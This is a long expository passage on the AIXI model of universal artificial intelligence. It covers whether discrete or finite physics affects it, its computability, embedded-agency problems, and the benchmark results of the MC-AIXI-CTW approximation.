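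Lamoureux, Carmona and colleagues (2026), in *Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts using IceCube High-Energy Starting Events*, compared 164 neutrinos with 746 bursts. They found a mild preference for a linear effect and no evidence for a quadratic one. Chance alone would produce a preference this strong 3.1% of the time. The result is weak evidence for a grid, because the best fit links only about one of the 164 neutrinos to a burst and puts $E_{QG}$ at about 5% of the Planck energy, which the limits from light would rule out if light and neutrinos behaved alike.

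Simple grids also face a theoretical objection. In 2004, John Collins and colleagues argued that interactions between particles would magnify a Planck-scale grid's effects to around 1% at ordinary energies unless the theory's constants cancelled them very precisely. Experiments rule out effects that large. Neither this argument nor the gamma-ray evidence excludes a smallest length that respects relativity, as in causal set theory, where spacetime is made of randomly scattered events.

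### Finitely many states without a grid

A region of space may have only finitely many distinguishable states even if space is continuous. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most

$$I=\frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln2}$$

bits of information. Otherwise, dropping the sphere into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the world, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. For ordinary matter the limit is about $2.6\times10^{43}$ bits per kilogram per metre of radius, so a 100-kilogram robot that fits inside a sphere with a radius of one metre holds at most $2.6\times10^{45}$ bits.

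Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe holds about $10^{90}$ bits in matter and radiation, or $10^{120}$ if gravity can store information too, and that it has performed at most $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang.

A particle in a box shows how a finite number of states differs from a grid. If the particle's energy has an upper limit, quantum mechanics allows only finitely many standing waves in the box. Each wave is smooth and extends through the whole box, so having finitely many of them doesn't divide the box into cells.

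Quantum states also vary continuously when only a few of them are distinguishable. The smallest quantum system, a qubit, has two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, but it can also be in any combination

$$\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|0\rangle+\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|1\rangle.$$

A measurement then gives 0 with probability $\cos^2(\theta/2)$. The angle $\theta$ can take any value in a continuous range, including uncomputable values. An agent that measures many qubits prepared in the same way can predict the outcomes as well as it can predict flips of the coin with uncomputable bias.

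### Discreteness is neither necessary nor sufficient

Many continuous laws are computable. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to its size. After one second it is $e\approx2.718$. A program can approximate this by dividing the second into $N$ steps and multiplying the quantity by $1+1/N$ at each step, with an error of about $e/(2N)$. For an error of one millionth, it needs about 1.4 million steps. The program can make the steps as short as it needs to for a given precision, and using them doesn't require time itself to be discrete. The same method works for any law in which the rate of change is computable and has a known limit on how quickly nearby states move apart.

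Conversely, a discrete world can follow an uncomputable rule, like the earlier environment that showed in each cycle whether another program halts. Many other discrete worlds are computable. One example is an infinite grid in which a fixed table determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. If the starting pattern is computable, a program can calculate any cell after any number of ticks, because only finitely many cells can have influenced it by then. The grid is computable because its rule and starting pattern are computable, not because it is discrete. It may still be impossible to decide whether a pattern will *ever* appear, but AIXI needs only the probability of the next percept.

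### An uncomputable wave

Continuous laws can also produce uncomputable results. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave in three dimensions that obeys the ordinary wave equation. A program can calculate its starting shape to any precision, but no program can do the same for its shape at a later time.

A simplified version of their example relies on focusing. Suppose the wave starts at rest, its height $f(r)$ depends only on the distance $r$ from a centre, and it travels at a speed of 1. The height at the centre at time $t$ is then

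$$u(0,t)=f(t)+t\,f'(t),$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the starting shape. Now number all computer programs and run them side by side. Let $a(n)$ be the number of the $n$th program to halt. Near $r=1$, add up ripples of the form

$$f(r)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-a(n)}\,\frac{\sin\big(2^n(r-1)\big)}{2^n}.$$

The $n$th ripple has a height of at most $2^{-n}$, so 20 ripples are enough to calculate $f$ to within a millionth. At $r=1$, $f$ itself is 0, but the slope of the $n$th ripple is $2^{-a(n)}$, however low the ripple is. At time 1, the height at the centre is therefore

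$$u(0,1)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-a(n)}.$$

In binary, the $k$th digit of this number is 1 if program $k$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. By Turing's theorem, no program can calculate these digits.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 that the result depends on how we measure the difference between two waves. The first 20 ripples match the height of $f$ closely but may be far off in slope, which matters physically because slope contributes to the wave's energy. If we call a starting shape computable only when a program can calculate both its height and slope, the example no longer qualifies. They proved that the later height is always computable from such starting data, and concluded that the example probably couldn't be used to build a machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

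A smallest length would also remove the problem in this example. If $r$ is in metres, every ripple from the 119th onwards has a wavelength shorter than the Planck length. Without those ripples, $u(0,1)$ is a finite sum that a program can calculate. But any lower limit on wavelength would have the same effect, with or without a grid.

The limited precision of sensors also reduces the problem. To read the 100th binary digit, the agent would have to measure the height to about one part in $10^{30}$. A real sensor delivers only a few digits, and a program can list them, so a single uncomputable height does not harm AIXI.

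### Is the physical world computable?

Hutter accepts that uncomputable physics could make AI on ordinary computers impossible. But he sees no need to build uncomputable devices into an AI system, and he believes Penrose's argument for uncomputable processes in the brain has loopholes.

Hutter takes more seriously the possibility that evolution found something like the number $\Omega$ and stored it in our genes. $\Omega$ is the probability that a universal machine halts on a random program, and its first $n$ binary digits contain the answers to about $2^n$ undecidable problems. If so, a short formula like AIXI's would lack an important part of human intelligence. Hutter offers no evidence that this happened.

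A world with randomness can still be computable in the relevant sense. A short program can calculate the probabilities of a Geiger counter's clicks, even though almost certainly no program can produce their exact sequence. Hutter expects the real world to be like this. Noise adds complexity to the agent's percepts in every cycle, but the rules behind them stay simple.

Eray Özkural went further in 2015 and argued, on physical grounds, that Solomonoff induction is complete for the physical world and applies fully to quantum mechanics. Such an argument has to assume that physical probabilities are computable, or at least close enough to computable ones. The known laws of physics support this assumption, but no finite set of observations can prove it, because a program can list any finite set of data.

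The physicist Nicolas Gisin denies that physical quantities have exact real-number values. A typical real number has infinitely many patternless digits, and he argues that a finite region of space can't contain that much information. In his view, an object in classical mechanics has no exact starting position, and the later digits of that position come into being by chance as time passes.

In the earlier chaotic system, a number doubled in every cycle and a new binary digit became visible. In the usual picture, that digit existed from the start but was too small to see, whereas Gisin holds that it didn't exist until then. The two pictures are the same environment for AIXI, because each new digit is a fair coin toss in both.

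### Quantum AIXI

*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) builds quantum mechanics into the agent model itself. The agent and the environment are quantum systems with finitely many distinguishable states, but their full states vary continuously, like that of the qubit. An action either measures a quantum state or changes it without measuring it. A measurement produces an outcome from an ordinary list, and the agent calculates its reward from that outcome, so the percepts are still classical and discrete.

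The universal prior becomes a weighted sum of quantum states:

$$\Xi_Q(a_1\ldots a_m)=\sum_Q 2^{-K_Q(Q)}\,\rho^Q(a_1\ldots a_m).$$

Here $Q$ is a quantum environment, $\rho^Q$ is the state it reaches after the agent's actions, and $K_Q(Q)$ is the length of the shortest program that lets a universal quantum computer approximate $Q$. If all measurements are compatible, the model reduces to ordinary AIXI. The new prior is still incomputable.

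Perrier states a convergence theorem: the expected error after $t$ cycles is proportional to $1/t$. The theorem assumes a form of ergodicity and measurements that reveal almost everything about the state. But Perrier only sketches a proof and calls convergence an open question, so Quantum AIXI doesn't yet have a guarantee comparable to Solomonoff's.

Ordinary AIXI doesn't need this extension to predict quantum experiments. A classical program can calculate the probabilities of measurement outcomes if the state and the operations are computable. The calculation may take extremely long, but AIXI is defined without limits on computing time or memory. For example, a general state of 300 qubits has $2^{300}\approx2\times10^{90}$ amplitudes, about the number of bits in Lloyd's estimate for all matter and radiation.

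Perrier argues that Bell's theorem creates a further obstacle. In a standard test, measurements on two separated particles match a required pattern about 85% of the time, whereas they could match it at most 75% of the time if each particle only followed instructions it carried. Perrier concludes that the classical universal prior gives no weight to such results. But AIXI's environments don't have to work through local instructions. If the agent's action sets both measuring devices and its percept contains both results, a short program can read the settings and print results with the quantum probabilities. The model fits less easily if two distant parts of the agent act separately, because AIXI has a single sequence of actions and percepts.

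The Kochen–Specker theorem shows that some quantum measurements can't simply reveal values that existed beforehand and don't depend on what else is measured. Perrier infers that the history alone is not enough to predict all future measurements. But AIXI doesn't have to assign these values in advance, since its environments receive the choice of measurement as an action before they return the result.

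Quantum mechanics also forbids copying an unknown state, so an agent can't repeat a measurement on a second copy. Perrier contrasts this with classical learning, where the same course of events can be replayed. AIXI can't replay events even in a classical world, because its interaction with the environment is never reset.

Quantum AIXI may still be useful for studying agents with quantum memories or quantum computers, but it doesn't remove the need to discretise. The angle by which an agent rotates a qubit is continuous, so a designer who wants a finite list of actions has to round it.

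### What the agent could notice

An agent sees far too little of the world for the world's physical limits to affect its predictions. With the sizes Hutter uses, an agent's lifetime history is $2^{16}\times2^{32}=2^{48}$ bits, or about 35 terabytes.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Action and percept of one cycle | $6.6\times10^4$ |
| Complete history of a lifetime | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |
| Bekenstein's limit for the 100-kilogram robot | $2.6\times10^{45}$ |
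| Lloyd's estimate for matter and radiation in the observable universe | $10^{90}$ |

It would take about $10^{31}$ such lifetimes to receive as many bits as the robot's own body could hold under Bekenstein's limit.

A Planck-scale grid would be detectable only if it changed the probabilities of the agent's percepts. Suppose the grid shifted the probability of a yes-or-no reading from 0.5 to 0.500001. By the formula used for the coin, each reading would add about $2\times10^{-12}$ nats of evidence, or less than 0.01 nats over all $2^{32}$ cycles. AIXI would then weigh the grid against the continuum almost entirely by the lengths of their programs.

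## Does a finite world undermine AIXI?

A finite world cannot contain an exact implementation of AIXI. If the universe holds only finitely many bits, so does every computer in it, but AIXI has to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running. AIXI can still serve as a standard for real agents, although some of its guarantees fail in a world that contains agents like it.

A fixed lifetime is a partial exception. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that the best policy for any one lifetime of $m$ cycles is a finite table, which a program can contain. But no program can compute the right table for every $m$, and the tables are enormous. With two possible percepts, two actions and 300 cycles, the table needs one bit for every sequence of percepts the agent might have seen before acting, or $2^{300}-1$ bits in total. This is again about the number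 in Lloyd's estimate for matter and radiation. The agent could avoid storing the table only if a shorter program generated the same entries.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose some program did. Then a computable environment could run that program alongside the agent, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions matched the program's, and give 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI would receive no reward by always matching the program, and because its predictions converge for the actions it takes, it would come to expect almost no reward from continuing. But as in Orseau's proof, the environment keeps at least its prior weight $w_\mu$, so AIXI would value a departure at $w_\mu$ or more. It would eventually depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes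 its actions.

Programs can still approximate some uncomputable functions. A function is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of answers that converges to the right one, even if the program never indicates how close it is. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it couldn't guide practical research. Hutter had claimed in 2003 that AIXI's actions meet it, but in their 2015 paper Leike and Hutter identify two obstacles.

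Ties are one problem. As a program improves its estimates of the values of two actions, it can always pick the action with the higher current estimate. If the true values differ, it eventually settles on the better action, but if they are equal, it may switch between the two forever. Accepting any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best solves this. The program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by more than $\varepsilon$, which happens only finitely often because the estimates converge.

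The other obstacle comes from programs that print some percepts and then nothing more, which Leike and Hutter interpret as the environment ending. With an infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future without rewards. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the agent chooses the 1. Their definition is also easier to approximate, because doing so doesn't require finding out which histories continue forever.

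We can measure how uncomputable each version is with halting oracles. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells whether any given program halts, and a program with access to one can calculate exactly the limit-computable functions. A second level of oracle answers the same question about programs that use the first, and so on. The following numbers of levels are enough:

| Version of AIXI | Best actions | Actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
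|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, given as an input | 2 | 1 |
| Infinite discounted future, original definition | 3 | 2 |
| Infinite discounted future, counting all rewards | 2 | 1 |

These are upper limits. For the original definition with an infinite future, Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, even nearly best actions cannot be computed in the limit. For an arbitrary universal machine, they prove only that AIXI is not computable. An agent that already knows its environment can compute nearly best actions without an oracle if that environment is computable, so AIXI's uncomputability comes more from learning with the universal prior than from planning.

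The main positive result is therefore a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon that is always within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value, and $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero as the agent ages. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal. Neither result helps a designer in a finite world much, because the designer can't tell from the program when its answer is good enough to act on, and Hutter conceded that the convergence is too slow to be of direct practical use.

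### The cost of AIXI$tl$

AIXI$tl$ is fully computable. It limits the length of programs to $l$ bits, their computing time per cycle to $t$ steps and the length of proofs to $l_P$ bits. Before its first cycle, it searches all strings of $l_P$ bits for proofs that a given program never overestimates its own future reward. In every cycle, it runs each program that has such a proof and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. The proof search takes about $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, in addition to the roughly $t\cdot2^l$ steps per cycle given earlier.

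Ignoring constant factors, AIXI$tl$'s set-up for proofs of 382 bits takes more than $10^{120}$ operations, Lloyd's limit for the universe so far. That is about the length of a 48-character text, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXI$tl$ is thus computable in theory, but only toy versions of it could run in our universe.

Hutter proves that AIXI$tl$'s estimate of its reward is always at least as high as that of any program within the three limits. The theorem compares the rewards that can be justified for each program, so AIXI$tl$ may reject a program that acts well but can't be proved to. It may also switch to a program that can't continue what another began, just as a chess player may struggle to take over somebody else's game. Hutter doesn't expect this problem if the switch happens between loosely connected episodes. AIXI$tl$ could therefore benefit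 from episodes, even though AIXI doesn't need them.

Limited computation also changes which tasks are easy. AIXI can learn to decrypt a message from its public key with very little data, because a short program can describe the decryption. That program is extremely slow because it has to factor a huge number, but in AIXI's theory only cycles of interaction matter, not computing time. A real agent may have no practical way to succeed in the same simple environment.

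### What the theorems promise within a finite life

Theorems about infinite time guarantee nothing about the first $2^{32}$ cycles, since an asymptotically optimal agent could waste them all. Solomonoff's bound is more informative because it limits the total prediction error, but it doesn't determine when the errors will occur or how much reward the agent will lose because of them. Hutter described proving bounds on AIXI's value that hold after finitely many cycles as the major theoretical challenge.

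Hutter calls for innate skills in embodied agents partly because such agents have too little time to learn those skills from experience. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it could learn to recharge.

### Restricting AIXI to finite-state environments

If the universe is finite, an agent might only need to consider environments with finite memory. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard takes this approach. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he objects that no finite calculation can derive AIXI's model of its environment from its history. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he replaces AIXI's programs with "finite stochastic loop programs", which can make random choices but have only finitely many states.

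The advantage is that the agent can compute its models. A program with $b$ bits of memory has at most $2^b$ states, or about a million for 20 bits. We can list these states with the probabilities of moving between them, then calculate the probability of any sequence of percepts with finitely many sums. We can also decide whether a deterministic program halts, because one that hasn't stopped after $2^b$ steps must have returned to an earlier state and will never stop. If the designer also limits the length of the programs, the agent can find the most probable one for its history by exhaustive search.

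The restriction excludes some simple environments. Suppose an environment prints a 1, then one 0, then a 1, then two 0s, and so on. A short ordinary program can do this forever, but a finite-state program eventually runs out of memory to count the 0s. This hardly matters within a lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles, because a few dozen bits are enough for the counting. More generally, a mixture of finite-state programs lacks the universal prior's guarantee of predicting about as well as any computable predictor.

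Restricting the agent to finite-state models makes the calculation possible in principle, but it is still too large for an agent inside its own world. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent in a finite universe will lack the resources to calculate his formulas exactly. The adversarial environment from Leike and Hutter's proof suggests why. If a perfect planner for all environments with $b$ bits of memory needed much less than $b$ bits itself, one of those environments could simulate it and reward every departure from its behaviour. A perfect planner therefore has to be at least about as large as the largest worlds it plans for.

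### AIXI as a standard of comparison

Hutter responds to the objection that AIXI can't be built by saying that it wasn't meant to be. In 2012 he described it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He had earlier suggested using it as a definition of intelligence from which researchers could derive specialised models, and argued that a formal theory is often a great step forward even if it is uncomputable. He also acknowledged that AIXI doesn't help with problems where the only difficulty is computing time, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

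This reply is partly convincing, because a standard doesn't have to exist in the world where people use it. But no finite agent can reach the standard AIXI sets, and that standard doesn't determine which finite agent is best. In 1995 Stuart Russell proposed one that does, called bounded optimality, under which the best agent is the program that performs best on a given computer. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, combine this with the universal prior by scoring every program of at most $l$ bits on its average performance across all computable environments. There are only finitely many such programs, so one of them is best. It is an ordinary program that runs on an ordinary computer, although no program can carry out the comparison in general.

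### When the world contains AIXI

No computable world contains AIXI. If one did, we could compute AIXI's actions by running the program for that world, but AIXI is incomputable. AIXI's class of environments consists essentially of computable worlds, so the class doesn't include a world that contains AIXI.

This does no harm as long as the rest of the world responds only to AIXI's actions. For example, if a robot sees its own arm move, a program can model this by taking the movement as input. A problem arises when percepts depend on AIXI's computation in some other way, for example if a screen shows what AIXI will do in the next cycle, or if a second AIXI is in the room. The learning problem is then no longer realisable, meaning that AIXI's hypotheses don't include the true environment. $K(\mu)$ is infinite, so Solomonoff's bound guarantees nothing. As with the coin of uncomputable bias, AIXI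 may still predict well if some computable predictor does, but against another AIXI there may be no such predictor.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat this as part of a broader problem. They call AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same material, has no fixed input and output channels, and may have to reason about or change itself. Their paper is an informal survey of unsolved problems, but it includes an example with a proof.

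An agent can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each action would bring. If it proves that taking the \$5 leads to more money than taking the \$10, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". If $P$ were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the \$5. The second half of $P$ would then be true because the agent didn't take the \$10, and an if-then statement with a false condition is always true. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove $P$. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5.

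This world is discrete, with only two actions and two payments. AIXI would take the \$10 because its formula treats each action as an input from outside and doesn't consider what follows from the agent's own program. AIXI is protected here by its assumption that the agent is separate from the world, and making the world discrete doesn't provide that separation.

### Agents that the world computes

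Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two steps. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, while a separate computer still runs the program. Then they let the environment run it too. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, $\rho$ the law of the world, $u$ a utility function and $\gamma_t$ a discount. The best agent is the starting content $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value according to

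$$V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)+V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\big].$$

AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every cycle, but this one has only a maximum over $\pi_1$, because the law of the world determines the probabilities of everything the agent does afterwards. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write $\pi_1$ make a genuine choice, and that these programmers are themselves part of the world.

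They illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in discrete ticks according to a fixed rule. The agent starts as a square block of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns from outside may destroy the heart, so the best starting block is the one that protects it longest. Space, time and states are discrete in this world, but after the first few ticks nothing marks where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

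Most of this is a definition rather than a theorem, but Orseau and Ring do show that if the environment can read the agent's program, no agent is asymptotically as good as all others in every environment. This is because for any agent, there is an environment that rewards every program except that agent's. They admit that we know far too little about $\rho$, the law of our universe, to solve the equation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

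### Which failures can be proved?

Wyeth and Hutter examine a smaller change to AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal prior to predict actions and percepts as one sequence, as if the same laws produced both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

In the simple test environment, each percept repeats the action the agent has just taken. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI's predictions from ever converging on the rule, even though the rule always holds. One difference is that in joint AIXI, a hypothesis that predicts every percept correctly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

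Rescaling the universal prior removes the failure in deterministic environments. The prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to noisy environments is an open problem.

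The negative result is also limited because it relies on a harmful, uncomputable sequence of actions that Wyeth and Hutter choose as an adversary would. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so we don't know whether it would behave badly in practice.

### Agents that predict themselves

Another solution is to make the environments as powerful as the agent. A reflective oracle answers queries about what programs will probably print, including programs that use the same oracle. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then prints the opposite, no definite answer can be right, so the oracle answers at random. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used such an oracle to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than its environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because at least one reflective oracle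 is limit computable. They think its main weakness is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in their framework of embedded universal predictive intelligence. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, and the convergence results described earlier require the true universe to be among them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this holds for their universal agents even when they share a world, so each can form consistent predictions of agents that are predicting it.

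They also prove that a prior that favours short programs makes the agent's own behaviour evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent's program is 1,000 bits long. A universe with two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, whereas one with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, so the universe with the copies gets far more weight. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent facing its copy may cooperate because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will too. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should count such evidence, and the proofs don't settle this.

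The framework therefore solves the problem of realisability but, like AIXI, is still too large for a finite computer to run exactly. Meulemans and colleagues propose it as a possible gold standard for agents that share a world.

### An agent smaller than its world

Research on continual learning assumes that an agent has limited capacity. Its big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton discussed in 2024, is that the world is always much bigger than the agent. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gives a version in which the world is so large and complex that designers can't foresee how an agent's design might need to change.

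Such an agent may have to keep learning even if the world's rules never change. For example, a robot that can store maps of only ten rooms has to overwrite old maps as it moves around a building with 1,000, and it may have to relearn a room when it returns. No final set of maps is best, so the robot shouldn't aim to converge on one. AIXI would remember every room it had seen, and its predictions would converge.

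Researchers usually model this by limiting the agent, for example by capping its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) criticises such limits as potentially ad hoc, and instead treats the agent as an automaton running inside a universal computer. The paper proves that this setup is equivalent to an agent interacting with a partially observable Markov decision process that has countably infinitely many states, where the agent sees only part of the state. The agent is therefore always constrained, however large it is. This world is discrete, since its states can be numbered, but it is not finite.

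The paper proposes interactivity as the goal for such an agent. Interactivity measures how well the agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. The paper also introduces a learning algorithm and an artificial test problem. The equivalence proof doesn't show that an agent with high interactivity would also collect much reward, which is what AIXI maximises.

The agent's limits may change too. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* points out that a long-lived agent may gain access to more and cheaper computing power. It also considers agents that control how often they make decisions. Such an agent would set the length of its own cycles, which AIXI's definition leaves to the designer.

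## How do working approximations of AIXI discretise, and how well do they do?

Working approximations of AIXI encode every action and percept as a short string of bits and replace the universal prior with a much smaller class of models. They come close to the best possible score in small games and mazes. However, this encoding works badly for continuous quantities, because numbers that are close together can have very different bit strings.

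AIXI$tl$ is computable but far too slow to run. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It learns with context tree weighting (CTW) instead of the universal prior, and plans with Monte Carlo (MC) search, which samples possible futures at random, instead of expectimax.

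### A maze written in bits

In one of the test domains, Cheese Maze, the agent is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 10 for finding the cheese, −1 for moving to a free cell and −10 for bumping into a wall. It senses only whether there is a wall on each side of its present cell. Suppose it moves right, from the top left corner into a corridor with walls above and below:

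| Part of the cycle | Value | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Right | 01 |
| Observation | Wall above, none to the right, wall below, none to the left | 1010 |
| Reward | −1, stored as 9 | 01001 |

The code for each action is arbitrary. The program stores rewards as non-negative whole numbers, so it first adds a constant (here 10) to each one. The whole cycle becomes the 11-bit string 01101001001.

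To predict a bit, the agent uses the bits just before it, called the context. A simple model might use only the last bit, while a more complicated one might go further back after a 0 than after a 1. Each model is a tree whose branches are the possible contexts, and each leaf counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the leaf gives the next bit a probability of

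$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1, which is a close relative of Laplace's rule.

CTW averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, with less weight for larger trees. It needs only one calculation at each node $n$:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,C_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

Here $C_n$ is the probability that the counts at node $n$ alone give to the bits seen there, and $P_{n0}$ and $P_{n1}$ are the results for the two contexts one bit longer. The formula gives half the weight to stopping at this node and half to looking one bit further back. In Cheese Maze the maximum depth is 96 bits, which allows more than $2^{2^{95}}$ trees, but each new bit changes only the 97 nodes on one path.

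The agent uses nine sets of trees, one for each percept bit. A context of 96 bits covers nearly nine cycles. Several cells of the maze look the same, so the mouse needs this memory to work out where it is from its recent moves.

The agent plans by simulating possible futures, with percepts sampled from its model. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation goes beyond the part of the future already explored, the agent picks the simulated actions at random. The average rewards converge to those of expectimax as the number of simulations grows. In a 4×4 grid world with four actions and two possible percepts, an exact search 12 cycles ahead would cover $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, futures. MC-AIXI-CTW did well there with 500 simulations per decision.

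Its planning differs from AIXI's in two ways. The agent always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead, which can make it procrastinate forever, as in the earlier stopping example. It is also too short-sighted to see the full benefit of exploring, so Veness and colleagues make it act at random some of the time, less often over time.

### Scores in nine small worlds

The table gives the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles, measured after the agent had learned and stopped exploring. Veness and colleagues state the best possible score only for Kuhn Poker, a three-card game. The other best possible scores in the table follow from the rules, and the one for Tiger assumes that a new game starts after the agent opens a door.

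| Domain | Bits per percept | Search horizon (cycles) | Experience (cycles) | Score | Best possible | Restarts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 2 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Rule not stated |
| Cheese Maze | 9 | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 | Not stated | Rule not stated |
| Tiger | 9 | 5 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 | Rule not stated |
| Extended Tiger | 11 | 4 | 50,000 | 3.97 | Not stated | Rule not stated |
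| 4×4 Grid | 2 | 12 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | At a random cell after each reward |
| TicTacToe | 21 | 9 | 500,000 | 0.60 | Not stated | New game |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 4 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Never |
| Kuhn Poker | 7 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.056 | New round |
| Pacman | 24 | 4 | Varied | Plotted only | Unknown | When Pacman is caught or has eaten everything |

In Tiger, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and then opens one. The agent scored above the long-run optimum by luck, which still affects the score over 5,000 cycles because opening the wrong door loses 100 points.

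Rock-Paper-Scissors is the only domain that clearly runs without restarts. The opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, which happens in a third of the random rounds, and then play paper to beat the repeated rock. The random rounds average 0 and one round in four is a certain win, so the average reward is 0.25 per round. The agent learned this strategy, or one equally good, from experience.

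MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms in every domain where Veness and colleagues compared them. But the domains require little planning. A simpler planner, which tries each first action and then acts at random, scored almost as well in six of the eight domains other than Pacman.

Pacman was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each cycle takes 26 bits including the action, so the agent's 96-bit context covered fewer than four cycles. This short context may explain the erratic behaviour, but the experiments didn't test that.

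### Why 7 and 8 are far apart

Suppose a sensor reports a whole number from 0 to 15 in four bits, and the reward is 1 if the number is 8 or more. The neighbours 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in every bit, as with the binary codes for actions. A context tree also starts from the latest bit, so its first branch separates odd numbers from even ones, including 7 from 8. It doesn't separate 7 from 15 (1111) until the fourth branch. After a few observations, the agent therefore generalises more readily from 7 to 15 than from 7 to 8.

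The reward depends only on the first bit of the reading, which the tree reaches last, so the tree needs 16 leaves and the agent must learn the reward at each one separately. Under CTW's prior, describing this tree takes 31 bits, compared with 3 bits for a tree that could branch on the first bit directly. With 16-bit readings, the tree needs 65,536 leaves and its description takes 131,071 bits. AIXI's universal prior doesn't have this problem, because a short program can check the first bit at any precision.

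Reversing the digits would solve the problem for this rule, since the first branch would then separate 0–7 from 8–15. But that branch would also separate 7 from 8, and the agent would have to learn from experience that they usually have similar consequences.

Finer rounding also reduces the number of cycles that a context of fixed length can cover. If the action and the reward take one bit each, a cycle with a four-bit reading takes six bits, so a 96-bit context covers 16 cycles. With a 16-bit reading, the same context covers five full cycles, and the tree would need a depth of 288 bits to cover 16. The computing time per bit grows only in proportion to the depth, but the number of possible contexts doubles with each bit of depth.

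The agent needs earlier readings to make up for the precision lost in rounding, so a tree of limited depth can only approximate even the steady motion of the object that moves $\sqrt2-1$ metres per cycle.

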